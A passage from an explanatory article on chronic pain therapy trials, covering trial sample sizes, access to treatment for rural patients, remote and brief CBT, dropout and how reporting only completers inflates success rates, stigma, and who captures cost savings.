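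To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in interference, researchers would need about 600 patients if they assigned them individually. If they assigned whole clinics, they would need more, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other and so each one adds slightly less information. With 30 patients per clinic and a typical degree of resemblance, the number rises to about 960, or 32 clinics. A trial of that size is feasible, since DeBar's team recruited more than twice as many people.

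Half a point is also a reasonable guess at the most that changing the goal alone would achieve. The Whole Health programme produced a gain of 0.77 points, but it changed the staff and the treatments as well as the goals.

### Who gets treatment and who finishes it

Patients benefit from an effective therapy only if they can get it. RESTORE excluded people whose English wasn't good enough for the questionnaires and people unwilling to travel to a clinic. Someone who cleans offices at night in a town without a trained physiotherapist would also have had trouble getting the treatment after the trial.

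Remote treatment was partly a response to shortages. The Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Remote programs effective for chronic pain, study finds* (2025) explains that CBT can be expensive and that there are too few mental health providers, especially in rural areas. In DeBar's trial, 44% of participants came from rural or medically underserved areas. A broader review, *Telemedicine for chronic pain management in rural populations*, finds that telemedicine improves access and reduces travel more consistently than it produces large or lasting reductions in pain intensity.

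A weaker treatment can do more good if it reaches more people. A health system might be able to afford either coaches for 100 patients or the online program for 1,000. At the three-month rates in DeBar's trial, the coaches would produce about 11 extra successes and the online program 58. That comparison holds only if patients outside the trial use the program as diligently as the trial's volunteers did. Many wouldn't, but the online program would still produce more successes than the coaches if it were only a quarter as effective as in the trial.

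Self-directed therapy needn't produce worse results than sessions with a clinician. RheumNow's *Self-Directed Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2026) summarises a trial in which people either worked through CBT themselves, with periodic personal feedback from staff, or had ordinary sessions with a clinician. After four months, the average interference score was 5.26 in the self-directed group and 6.23 in the clinician group. People who can do the therapy at home also don't have to take an afternoon off for it.

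Treatment can also be shorter. The VA developed a version of CBT for primary care with six half-hour appointments. *Brief cognitive behavioral therapy for chronic pain rapidly improves pain interference* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which patients who received it had a clinically significant improvement by the middle of treatment, while patients in usual care did not.

Many people stop treatment early. In an earlier VA study cited by Goodie and colleagues, patients came to 4.9 appointments on average, and 47% completed all six. Their PEG scores improved over the first three appointments and hardly changed after that. Three appointments may be enough for most people, or the patients who were going to improve may have done so quickly and some of the others may have given up.

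Dropout also makes results look better than they are when a clinic counts only the people who finish. If 100 patients start a course, 47 finish and 30 of those improve, the clinic can truthfully advertise that 64% of patients who finished got better. A patient deciding whether to start needs to know how many of the 100 improved, which is 30 plus any dropouts who got better. The 94.8% completion rate in DeBar's trial counts patients who completed follow-up, whether or not they completed the sessions.

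Some patients never start treatment. Goodie and colleagues write that patients with chronic pain often hesitate to follow up a referral to a mental health clinic because of stigma and a feeling that medicine has rejected them. Billing can reinforce this. At the National Academies workshop, the psychologist Carol Greco said that psychologists and social workers use mental health codes, which may lead others to assume that the patient's problem is mental rather than physical. The American military responds by putting psychologists or social workers in primary care clinics, so that patients can see them in the same place as their own doctor. Since 2013, its policy has called for at least one in every clinic with 3,000 or more enrolled patients.

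Whether anyone pays for this depends on who gets the savings. In RESTORE, cognitive functional therapy cost society about A$5,300 less per person than usual care, or A$8,200 less with the sensors, counting lost productivity. The first estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about A$10,500. Part of the saving would go to employers, whose staff are back at work, while a clinic or health insurer pays for the seven sessions. A country with one public budget for health care and disability benefits has a clearer reason to pay for the treatment than an insurer whose members may leave next year.
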